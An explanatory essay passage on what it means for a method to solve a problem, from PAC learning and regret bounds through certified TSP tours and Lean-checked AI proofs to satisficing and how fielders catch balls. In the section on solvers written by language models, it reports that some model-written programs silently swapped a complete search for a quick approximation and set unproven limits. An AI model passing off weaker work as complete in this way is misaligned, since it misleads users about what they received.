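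Exact methods may also be improving. For decades researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving certain logical puzzles exactly must take time that grows exponentially with their size. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports that preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude claim to refute it, which would give exact methods for vertex cover that take less than exponential time. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) accepts the refutation but describes the new algorithms as only slightly faster than exponential. That is still far from polynomial time, so there is still reason to use approximation.

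### Probably approximately correct learning

A learner is given only some cases and has to answer for others, whereas a program looking for a vertex cover is given the whole graph. A guarantee for a learner must therefore allow for what the examples happen to leave out. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) defined what later became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The definition applies to rules that answer yes or no, such as a rule for recognising mammals.

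Valiant's original version uses a single number *h* to set both the accuracy and the reliability of the learner, and it forbids the learned rule to say yes when the right answer is no. He noted that one could use two numbers and allow both kinds of error, as most later authors do. In that form, a class of rules is learnable if there is one algorithm such that

for every correct rule in the class, every distribution of cases, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm produces a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same distribution.

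The algorithm comes first in these conditions, so its designer knows the class of rules but cannot tailor the algorithm to the correct one. "Every distribution" means that the examples can favour any kind of case, and the designer needn't know which. "Every ε and δ" lets the user ask for any accuracy and reliability short of perfection. Valiant also required the running time to be polynomial in *h*, in the size of the correct rule and in the number of features that describe a case, so it can grow as the user asks for more accuracy, but not exponentially.

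The two remaining conditions give the theory its name. *Review of Probably Approximately Correct, by Leslie Valiant* explains them with a learner that sees a random sample of animals, each marked as a mammal or not. The sample will probably contain no platypus or echidna, so the learner may conclude that all mammals bear live young. That rule is approximately correct, because it fails only on those rare animals. With extremely bad luck, every mammal in the sample would be a platypus or an echidna, and the learner might conclude that mammals lay eggs. No algorithm can rule out such a sample, so the guarantee is only that the rule will *probably* be approximately correct. But if platypuses and echidnas made up 99.9 per cent of the mammals the learner would ever meet, the egg-laying rule would be approximately correct. The guarantee can therefore cover every distribution, as long as the examples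 and the later cases come from the same one.

Valiant's own illustration is an urn with a huge number of marbles of *S* different types. After 2*h*(*S* + ln *h*) random draws, the probability is above 1 − 1/*h* that the types seen make up all but a fraction 1/*h* of the urn. For ten types and *h* = 100, about 2,920 draws are enough. The formula doesn't depend on how many marbles there are or how common each type is. A type that the sample misses is probably rare, so it will seldom turn up in later draws.

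The same reasoning gives a simple bound when the learner chooses from a finite set *H* of candidate rules, or hypotheses, one of which is correct. The learner reports any hypothesis that agrees with all *m* examples. Consider a bad hypothesis, one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. It agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with *m* independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). This is no more than δ if

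*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each animal, and a hypothesis can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or allow either. This gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 hypotheses. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 10 × (10.99 + 3.00), so 140 examples are enough. They cover at most 14 per cent of the 1,024 possible combinations of features.

In this formula, the number of examples needed rises much faster with greater accuracy than with greater reliability. Reducing the permitted error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises the number from 140 to 1,399, while reducing the chance of failure from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises it only from 140 to 179.

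A learner needs enough computing time as well as enough examples. With 100 features there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ hypotheses, and 1,129 examples would still be enough, but no computer could try each hypothesis in turn. For rules of this kind, the learner can instead start by requiring every feature to match the first positive example, then drop any requirement that a later positive example violates. For other classes, no such shortcut seems possible. Valiant pointed to encryption, which computers carry out easily. A good scheme stays secure even against someone who can see how it encodes messages they choose, so no fast learner can work out the encoding from examples.

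The bound is of little practical use for a large neural network. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has so many possible settings that the formula requires more than 220 million examples for the same ε and δ. But a tester can apply the formula to a finished network. There is then only one hypothesis, so |*H*| = 1 and the formula gives 30 examples. A network that errs on more than 10 per cent of cases has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting 30 fresh random cases all right, no matter how it was trained.

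Both calculations assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. The proof needs this assumption because it uses a hypothesis's error rate on future cases as its chance of failing on each example. If the distribution changes, a hypothesis can pass every example and still fail on most future cases, so Valiant's guarantee no longer applies.

The bound also assumes that some hypothesis in the set is correct. Without that assumption, 734 examples are enough to estimate the error rates of all 59,049 hypotheses to within 10 percentage points, again with 95 per cent probability. The learner can then choose one that is nearly as good as the best in the set, but even the best may be poor.

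### No free lunch

A learner that assumes nothing about the correct rule has no basis for predicting labels it has not seen. Three points are enough to show this. Each has the label 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labellings. The learner sees the labels of two points and guesses the third. Two labellings fit what it has seen, one with a 0 on the third point and one with a 1, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. Over all eight labellings, every method of guessing is therefore right exactly half the time, whether it repeats the label it has seen most often or picks the opposite.

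David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this in the 1990s, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who predicts, on three successive mornings, whether the porridge will be tasty. There are 128 possible prediction methods and eight possible histories. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

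Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. One objection is that real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible ones. Giving every labelling the same weight amounts to assuming that the cases a learner has seen carry no information about the rest, which makes learning impossible. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that this assumption contradicts experience, since people and machines do learn.

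Wolpert never denied that some algorithms work better than others in practice. He argued that anyone who wants a formal justification for an algorithm must first show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the equal weights and hasn't done so. They also question whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to whole possible worlds in this way. Their reply refutes the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but they accept the weaker claim that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well.

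Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe many standard learning algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a model that specifies which rules are under consideration. Such an algorithm can be the best way to use the data given that model, even though nothing guarantees that the model fits the world.

The guarantee in the animal example depends heavily on limiting which labellings the learner considers. Ten features give 1,024 possible animals, which can be labelled in 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways. The learner considered only 59,049 of these. If it had allowed every labelling, the formula would have required 7,128 examples, about seven times the number of possible animals. The guarantee would still be true, but a learner could satisfy it by memorising nearly every animal it was likely to encounter. Balduzzi, in *Falsifiable =⇒ Learnable*, links excluding possibilities to learning more generally.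 He proves that if a theory is falsifiable, meaning that some observations would count against it, then an optimal prediction strategy exists.

### Regret bounds

A learner needs no assumption about where cases come from if its maker accepts a relative guarantee. Suppose ten rules each predict every morning whether it will rain. Each morning the learner chooses one to follow, and by evening it knows which rules were right. Its regret over 1,000 days is the number of errors it made minus the number made by the best single rule. Cepheus kept this kind of quantity small at each decision.

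One standard method gives each rule a weight, starting at 1. Each morning it picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Each evening it multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. With *N* rules and *T* rounds, the best choice of η keeps the expected regret to at most

√(*T* ln *N* / 2).

For 10 rules and 1,000 days, the limit is about 34 extra errors. It applies to the average over the learner's random choices, so an unlucky run can exceed it.

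The proof tracks the total weight of the rules. The learner's chance of being wrong each day is the share of the weight on wrong rules, so the total falls fastest when the learner is most likely to be wrong. But the total is never less than the weight of the best rule, which drops only when that rule makes a mistake. It follows that the learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds the best rule's by at most ln *N*/η + η*T*/8. In the example, η = 0.136 makes each term about 17, and each mistake then reduces a rule's weight by about 13 per cent.

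None of this requires the days to resemble one another. An enemy who knew the method could even choose each day's weather, as long as they did so before seeing the learner's random choice for that day. The randomness is essential because an enemy who could predict the learner's choices could make it wrong every day. One of the two rules "always rain" and "never rain" would still be right at least half the time, so a learner with those two rules available could have a regret of 500 or more.

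The bound also grows slowly with the number of rules. Using a million rules instead of ten would raise it only from 34 to about 83, though the learner would have to keep track of them all. With ten rules over 100,000 days, the bound is about 339, or roughly one extra error every 300 days.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the best rule is any good. If the best of the ten is wrong on 480 days out of 1,000, the bound allows 514 errors, more than the roughly 500 expected from tossing a coin. The bound can also be weak when the world changes. Suppose one rule is right for the first 500 days and wrong afterwards, another does the reverse, and none of the rest does better overall. The best single rule then makes 500 errors and the bound allows 534, although someone who switched rules halfway would have made none. The regret bound still holds after a shift, unlike the PAC guarantee, but it may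 ensure very little.

Regret is also harder to interpret when opponents react to the learner, because it compares rules only on the cases that actually arrived. Spammers would have written different messages if they had faced a different filter, and regret doesn't measure how well that filter would have done against those messages.

### The original problem or a weaker one

One method for finding a vertex cover repeatedly picks an uncovered edge and adds both its ends to the cover. On the path a-b-c-d, it can return all four points when two are enough, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding the smallest cover. It does exactly solve another well-defined problem, which is to find a cover at most twice the size of the smallest in any graph.

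Computer scientists often restate approximation as the task of telling two kinds of input apart. In *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024), approximating vertex cover within a factor α becomes the task of telling graphs that have a cover of at most *k* points from graphs in which every cover needs at least α*k*. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) calls the two tasks equivalent. The simple method always separates graphs that have a cover of at most *k* points from graphs that need more than 2*k*, because it uses at most 2*k* points on the first kind and more than 2*k* on the second. Its answer is uninformative for graphs in between, but the restated problem doesn't include them.

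Solving the weaker problem can be much less useful than solving the original. The points outside a vertex cover never have an edge between them, so finding the smallest cover also finds the largest set of points with no edges among them. An approximate cover may not do this. On the path, the smallest cover leaves a and d, which is the largest possible set of this kind, while the cover of all four points leaves none. A method that is within a factor of 2 on one problem can therefore fail completely on another, even when an exact solution to the first would also solve the second.

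In PAC learning, the algorithm must be judged separately from the rule it produces. The algorithm in the animal example exactly solves the problem of producing, with probability at least 95 per cent, a rule that is wrong on at most 10 per cent of new cases. The rule may still misclassify platypuses, and its user cannot tell from the guarantee alone whether the rule came from one of the unlucky samples.

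Someone who asks for the smallest cover sometimes has no reason to care that a method solves a different problem exactly. But people often ask for a minimum as a convenient substitute for something looser, as Simon's account of how people prepare problems for a solver would suggest. The museum may have asked for the fewest guards only because it had a budget. If it can afford twice the minimum, the approximate method meets its need on any floor plan, and if it can't, it knows before hiring anyone that the guarantee is too weak.

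## Unreliable methods whose answers can be checked

Unlike the edge-picking method for vertex cover, some methods have no advance guarantee and fail most of the time, but they can still settle a case beyond doubt if someone can check their answer. For example, a program that looks for the factors of 8,051 by guessing may run for hours without success. But if it outputs 83 and 97, a single multiplication confirms that the answer is correct, even though the program was guessing.

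In terms borrowed from logic, a method is sound if every answer it gives is correct, and complete if it answers every instance. An exact solution is both. The guessing program becomes sound if it multiplies the two numbers as a last step and discards the guess when the product is wrong. It remains incomplete, because it may never find the factors. Soundness alone is easy, since a program that always reports "unknown" never gives a wrong answer. The value of a sound method therefore depends on how often it can answer the instances people care about.

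Some answers are much harder to check than a multiplication. If someone proposes a vertex cover of 40 points, a computer can quickly confirm that it touches every edge. But confirming that 39 points would not have been enough requires a separate proof, because that is a claim about every possible set of 39 points.

### The halting problem

For some problems, no method can be both sound and complete. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. Running the program settles the question if it stops, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no mechanical method can decide every question of this kind. His proof concerned machines that print digits, and later writers restated it in terms of halting.

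Suppose a program H always gave the right answer, "halts" or "runs forever", for any program and any input. A program is text, so it can also serve as an input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out what P does when given its own text. D loops forever if H's answer is "halts" and stops if it is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answers. H is wrong in this case, so H cannot exist.

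The same construction gives a case that a sound method must leave undecided. If a method always finishes but may report "unknown", D can be written to stop in that case too. Either definite answer about D, run on its own text, would be false, so a sound method must report "unknown". Anyone who knows that the method is sound can then work out that D stops. A programmer could add this case to the method by hand, but the extended method would have a new D that it could not decide.

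### Termination provers

Termination provers are programs that try to establish whether other programs always stop. They are compatible with Turing's proof because they can return "unknown".

A prover can justify a "yes" by finding a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever, such as the remainder in Euclid's algorithm. It can justify a "no" by finding a set of situations that the program can enter but never leave. For example, a loop that subtracts 2 from a whole number until the result is exactly 0 never ends if it starts from 7. It goes to 5, 3, 1, −1 and so on, and every result is odd, while 0 is even. A prover would likely answer "unknown" for the loop that halves even numbers and replaces an odd number *n* by 3*n* + 1 until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this loop stops from every positive whole number, and mathematicians tried for decades to prove it without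 success.

A prover may try thousands of candidates before it finds a suitable quantity, but to check one, it only has to show that each step of the loop lowers that quantity. The check is the same whether the candidate came from a list of standard formulas, a lucky guess or a neural network trained on recordings of the program. AProVE, a prover developed at RWTH Aachen University, can also write out many of its proofs for a separate program, CeTA, to check. CeTA's developers used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove CeTA correct.

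These tools are useful because most programs people write, unlike D, stop for fairly simple reasons. A programmer who gets a "yes" knows that the program will not hang, and one who gets "unknown" can simplify the loop and try again. But the answer applies to the program as the prover represents it. A loop that adds 1 to a number as long as the number is positive never ends if whole numbers can grow without limit. In Java, it ends after about two billion steps, when an ordinary integer overflows and becomes negative.

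### The 85,900-city tour

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes a famous instance whose 85,900 "cities" come from a chip application at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits.

The Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun worked on it with LKH, a heuristic, which is a method that often gives good answers but has no guarantee. LKH starts with some tour, removes a few links, and reconnects the pieces differently if that makes the tour shorter. It repeats this until it finds no more improvements. A table at the University of Waterloo lists 15 successive record tours. The first, from 1991, was 142,514,146 units long, and the last, which Helsgaun found on 2 May 2004, was 142,382,641. The 1991 tour was already within 0.1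 per cent of the last one. But later tours had beaten all 14 earlier records, and nothing in LKH's output showed that the fifteenth could not be beaten too.

A separate computation, run in 2005 and 2006 with a program called Concorde, proved that no shorter tour exists. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes the proof. The program calculates a lower bound, a length that no tour can be shorter than, and raises it until it equals the length of the known tour.

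For example, suppose six cities form two groups of three, with links of length 1 within a group and 10 between groups. Each link gets a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses it and 0 that it doesn't, and the values at each city must add up to 2. Every tour obeys this rule, but so do two separate triangles with a total length of 6, so the rule proves only that no tour is shorter than 6. A second rule requires the links between the groups to have a total value of at least 2, because a tour has to leave each group and come back. The lowest possible total length is then 24, from two links of length 10 and four of length 1. A tour of that length exists, and this proves that it is the shortest without listing the others.

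For the 85,900 cities, 18,312 such rules gave a lower bound about 963 units below Helsgaun's tour. To close the gap, Concorde chose a set of cities and split the possible tours into those that cross its boundary exactly twice and those that cross it at least four times. These two groups include every tour, because a round trip always crosses a boundary an even number of times. Concorde calculated a lower bound for each group and kept splitting until every bound was above 142,382,640. All the lengths are whole numbers, so no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641.

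The computation took more than 136 years of processor time, which makes it very hard to repeat. Applegate and his co-workers therefore published the tour, the splits and the numbers behind each bound, together with a checking program of 6,646 lines. The check took about 569 hours on one machine. The software that finds the bounds rounds its numbers and often returns slightly invalid results, so the checker adjusts the stored numbers to make each bound valid, if a little lower, and then adds them up without any rounding.

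The search for the shortest tour of 81,998 South Korean bars combined a heuristic with a proof in much the same way. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Helsgaun received the data in December 2024 and found his best tour the next day, and that proving it optimal took another two months. His tour made the proof easier, because Concorde could discard any group of tours whose lower bound was above the length of his.

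Without a proof that no shorter tour exists, even a long-standing record may be beaten. In February 2021 Helsgaun set a record for a tour of the whole world, about 7.5 million kilometres long. It stood until October 2025, when Yuichi Nagata found a tour 44 metres shorter, according to the University of Waterloo.

### Solvers written by language models

Large language models, which learn from text and code, can write programs for problems like these. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 scheduling, packing, routing and similar problems, with 4,577 instances in all. Each model wrote a program for a problem, and the researchers ran it on that problem's instances, allowing 256 seconds for each. They counted an answer as correct only if it met all the requirements and, where the problem asked for the best answer, was optimal.

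They compared three set-ups. In the first, the model designed the whole search itself in Python. In the second, it used Python only to describe the problem to CP-SAT, an exact solver, which then did the searching. For vertex cover, such a description would give each point a variable that is 0 or 1, require the two variables at the ends of every edge to add up to at least 1, and specify that the total of all the variables should be as small as possible. In the third, the model wrote the description in MiniZinc, a language made for the purpose, and the same solver did the searching.

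The researchers also tried two prompts. In the plain prompt they asked for a correct program, and in the speed prompt they also asked for techniques to speed up the search, such as tighter limits on the variables or a better order for trying their values. The table gives the percentages for the plain prompt first.

| Set-up | Model | Instances answered correctly | Returned answers that were correct |
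|---|---|---|---|
| Python alone | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1 → 29.5 | 60.9 → 51.9 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4 → 63.0 | 81.2 → 80.7 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 → 64.0 | 85.6 → 84.1 |
| Python with solver | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.9 → 36.5 | 83.9 → 67.8 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 70.2 → 71.1 | 89.3 → 88.7 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 → 72.2 | 87.8 → 88.7 |
| MiniZinc with solver | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.0 → 26.9 | 88.8 → 83.3 |
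| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 52.2 → 54.1 | 92.4 → 90.6 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.4 → 50.8 | 92.5 → 89.1 |

The speed prompt produced a median speed-up of only 12 per cent at most. In the two Python set-ups the median was about zero, and 40 to 63 per cent of the instances that both versions solved ran slower. Correctness moved a few points either way for the two stronger models, but DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest, clearly got worse. Its plain Python programs returned answers on 57 per cent of instances instead of 48 per cent, but the number of correct answers barely rose. Some programs had replaced a complete search with a quick approximation without warning. In others, the model had set limits on the solver's answer without proving them. GPT-5.3-Codex's limits were usually correct, while DeepSeek-V3.2's were often unfounded.

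Every model gave the most correct answers when it described the problem to the solver from Python. The solver's search is complete, and it either proves that its answer is optimal or runs out of time, so the model only has to state the requirements correctly. A plain Python program returns whatever answer the model's own procedure finds, which may meet the requirements without being the best. MiniZinc programs had the same advantage as the solver called from Python, and the answers they returned were right most often, but they returned far fewer. Wang and his co-workers attribute this to the models' weaker command of MiniZinc.

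The solver's answers were still wrong in roughly one case in ten, or more for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers examined 750 of the wrong answers from the set-up that combined Python with the solver. In every one, the model had mistranslated the problem and the solver had correctly solved the mistranslated version. Most often the model had dropped a requirement or two from a long description, or had misunderstood the format of the answer. Sometimes it had recognised a familiar problem and described that one instead.

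### Machine-checked proofs

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel goes through the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. As with a termination proof, it doesn't matter who or what wrote it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean.

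One example is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If the proof is correct, it is NP-hard to approximate vertex cover within any constant factor below 2. A day after the proof's release, the computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he was "pretty sure" of it because of its Lean certificate, although apparently no human had understood it yet.

The results without a Lean proof are much less well supported. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day. A wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable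 but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and only one of those seven had a formal check.

A proof that passes the check may still prove the wrong statement. The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person has to judge whether that statement matches the intended conjecture. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, about an earlier OpenAI release, points out that a mistake here triggers no error and leaves a true theorem that isn't the intended one. Such mistakes are easy to make. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a conjecture about differences can become trivially true or false in translation. A reader also has to check that the code adds no assumptions and leaves no step marked as unfinished.

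OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, is a confusing case. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof but had learned little from it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. If he is right, the problem is settled, but the Lean check does not support the paper's argument.

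In October OpenAI announced a proof of the first part of another famous problem, whether Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists compared the Lean statement with the intended problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim "to fully understand" the 1,147 pages of the written version. They didn't need to, because people checking a Lean proof have to understand only the statement and the definitions it uses.

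### Whether the learner solved it

When OpenAI's model produces a correct proof of an open conjecture, it can fairly be said to have solved that problem, just as Andrew Wiles solved Fermat's Last Theorem. Solving one conjecture doesn't require a general method for proving conjectures, and Wiles didn't have one. The model doesn't either, since it produced publishable results on only a fraction of the roughly 4,000 problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which would help others judge where the model is reliable.

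No sound method can settle every mathematical question. "This program never stops" is a mathematical statement, so a method that settled all such statements would solve the halting problem. At best, people can build a sound method that answers more and more of the questions they ask. A model is sound in this sense if every proof has to pass Lean before release and someone also checks the statements. OpenAI's October release did not meet this standard, because more than half of the main results had no Lean proof.

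The language models that write solvers can come closer to a general method. If a model describes a problem correctly, the program it writes can solve every instance of that problem, given enough time, because the solver is sound and complete. It is then reasonable to say that the program solves the problem, though the model that wrote it may still get the next problem wrong.

Checking an answer also doesn't show where it came from. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts that the model had instead found published papers that the keeper of the list of open problems didn't know about. The proofs in those papers could have passed any check, even though other mathematicians had written them.

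## Good enough without a guarantee

Many decisions come with neither a proof nor a way to check the answer. Someone who sells a house never learns what the next buyer would have offered. Yet economic theory long described people as choosing the best of all their options, which requires knowing every option, its likely results and how much they value each result. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people do such calculations in any complicated situation, and he proposed a simpler procedure that they might actually use.

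### Taking the first acceptable option

Simon's house seller receives offers one after another and has to accept or refuse each before the next arrives. The seller sets an acceptance price, perhaps $15,000, and takes the first offer above it. An offer of $25,000 would be better than one of $16,000, but the seller never gets to choose between them. Psychologists call a standard like the acceptance price an aspiration level. It rises if satisfactory options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find. A year later Simon called this way of choosing satisficing.

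Simon thought chess players did something similar. A player who sees a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another. He tried this kind of search on two positions from the middle of a game. Eight moves by each side could be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways, but by looking only for a clearly good move, he could examine fewer than 100 lines.

A seller who knew how likely each offer was could calculate the best acceptance price for each day. Simon showed that it equals the average price the seller would get by refusing that day's offers and continuing as well as possible. Suppose the seller has three days, gets one offer a day that is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell by the third. The last offer will be $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above that. A seller who refuses the first offer and follows this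 plan will get $16,250 on average, so that is the right acceptance price for the first day. To calculate these prices, though, the seller must know the distribution of offers on every remaining day. Simon expected real sellers to start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in.

In his 1956 paper, he turned to the environment in which a creature makes choices. He imagined an animal that needs only food, which lies in scattered heaps on a mostly bare surface. The animal wanders until it sees a heap, then goes to it. This might be enough to keep it alive. Suppose one place in a thousand has food, and the animal sees 50 new places with each step and can take 200 steps between meals. It sees 10,000 places before it starves, and the chance that none has food is about 1 in 22,000. If food becomes ten times rarer, that chance rises to 37 per cent, even though the animal behaves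 the same way. Evolved behaviour often fails after such changes.

Simon concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimise. Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light*, a report on a 2026 seminar, describes how the researcher Mani Hamidi extends this to evolution. He points to computer searches that keep every candidate above a minimum standard and never rank the survivors. When another researcher, David Abel, asked where the standard comes from, Hamidi answered that evolution supplies it, through mechanisms that still need explaining. He also accepted that organisms within one niche compete to be fitter, so survival does not always depend on meeting a fixed standard.

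### Which problem the satisficer solves

Suppose a tenant has a list of twenty flats, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points to her. She has to view a flat to learn its worth, and she loses 2 points per viewing for the time and trouble. The flats stay available, so if none meets her standard she can go back to the best one. The table gives her average results.

| Plan | Viewings | Worth of the flat | Worth after costs |
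|---|---|---|---|
| View all twenty and take the best | 20 | 95.2 | 55.2 |
| Take the first worth at least 30 | 1.4 | 65.0 | 62.1 |
| Take the first worth at least 70 | 3.3 | 85.0 | 78.3 |
| Take the first worth at least 80 | 4.9 | 89.8 | 80.0 |
| Take the first worth at least 95 | 12.8 | 95.0 | 69.3 |

The best standard is 80. If she already has a flat worth 80, another viewing has a one-in-five chance of finding a better one, which would be better by 10 points on average. The expected gain is 2 points, the same number she loses by viewing. A tenant who guesses 70 loses less than 2 points, but one who guesses 30 or 95 loses much more, so satisficing works well here only if the standard is reasonable.

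"Find a flat on this list worth at least 70" is a well-defined problem that the tenant can solve exactly. She views flats until one qualifies, and if the list runs out first, she reports that there is none. This method is sound and complete. But the first flat worth at least 70 is the best on the list only about one time in five, so the method usually fails to find the best flat. It is close to the best method for a third problem, getting the highest average worth after costs.

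All of this requires the standard to stay fixed. If the tenant lowers hers from 70 to 60 after a bad week and takes a flat worth 63, she has not found one worth at least 70. Simon pointed out that a falling standard tends to guarantee that the searcher eventually finds something satisfactory. Lowering the standard is sensible in everyday life, but it is a poor way to judge a method, because almost any method would succeed if people could choose the problem after seeing what the method can do.

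Asking for a good answer instead of the best one doesn't always make a problem easy. It helps in Simon's production planning example, where planners check that a plan stays within the available labour and steel, and can treat a minimum return as one more limit. It may not help at all with vertex cover. A fast method for checking whether any given number of guards is enough would also find the smallest number, since the museum could try 40, then 39, and so on until the answer was no.

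Some economists reply that satisficing is optimisation that takes into account the time, effort and money spent searching. Simon allowed that if someone could measure all these amounts, it would make sense to speak of an optimal amount of persistence, but he argued that people generally don't know them. The tenant who takes the first flat above 70 may be within 2 points of the optimum and have no way to find out.

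### Running to catch a ball

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that someone who catches a ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations to predict its path. He added that something functionally equivalent to the calculation happens unconsciously. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disagrees. In his account, a fielder who sees a ball high in the air fixes his gaze on it, starts to run, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. He reaches the ball without calculating where it will land.

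The geometry is simplest for a ball coming straight towards the fielder. Let α be the angle between the ground and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. Its tangent, tan α, is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder (both measured from eye level). Without air resistance, a ball that stays up for *T* seconds has a height of ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) after *t* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If its forward speed is *u*, its distance from a fielder standing at the landing place is *u*(*T* − *t*). Dividing one by the other gives

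tan α = *gt* / 2*u*,

which grows at a steady rate. For a fielder standing anywhere else along the ball's line, it doesn't. The following figures are for a ball with a forward speed of 15 metres per second that stays up for 3 seconds, watched by a fielder who stands still.

| Where the ball lands | tan α after 1 second | tan α after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres in front of the fielder | 0.28 | 0.49 |
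| At the fielder | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 5 metres behind the fielder | 0.39 | 0.98 |

The growth of tan α slows down if the ball is going to land in front of the fielder and speeds up if it is going to land behind. The fielder can therefore run forwards when the growth slows and backwards when it speeds up, at whatever speed makes it steady again. Researchers call this optical acceleration cancellation.

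Seville Chapman proposed the idea in 1968 for balls without air resistance and fielders who run at a constant speed. Neither condition is realistic. Air resistance alone can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 per cent. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, gave an argument that requires neither condition. If the ball lands in front of the fielder, α falls to 0°, and if it passes overhead, α reaches 90°, where the tangent is infinite. If the fielder instead keeps tan α growing steadily until the ball comes down, tan α is still positive and finite when the ball's height reaches zero. This is possible only if the horizontal distance also reaches zero, which means the ball and the fielder are in the same place. The argument holds for any path of the ball and any steady rate of growth.

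They also showed that keeping α itself constant is a poor rule while the ball is still rising. To keep the angle from growing, a fielder would have to back away from the ball, even if it was going to land in front of him, and then run back in. Gigerenzer's version avoids this because it begins when the ball is already high.

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers 45 metres from a bowling machine, which fired about 50 balls at each of them at unpredictable speeds. The fielders waited about half a second and then ran so that tan α grew almost steadily. Only three of a sample of 42 successful catches showed a statistically reliable departure from this. Their running speeds had no such regularity. They accelerated throughout long runs, but on short ones they sped up and then slowed down. They were still moving when they made the catch unless they had only a metre or two to run.

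A fielder who knew where the ball would land could go there and wait. To see whether he would, McLeod and Dienes raised the angle of the machine so that the ball took about four seconds instead of three to reach much the same place. The fielder ran more slowly and again arrived at the same time as the ball. This comparison rests on three catches for each angle. It supports the idea that fielders follow a rule that gets them to the right place without identifying it beforehand. But a fielder could know the landing place without using that knowledge, and McLeod and Dienes noted that they had not tested what the fielders knew.

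### When the rule fails

The argument for the rule assumes that the fielder can run fast enough. In one miss that McLeod and Dienes filmed, the fielder started back too slowly and accelerated throughout the flight, but the ball still passed just over his outstretched hand. The rule gave him no reason to stop trying. Fielders do judge whether they can reach a ball, but Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, conclude that fielders don't base this judgement on optical acceleration cancellation.

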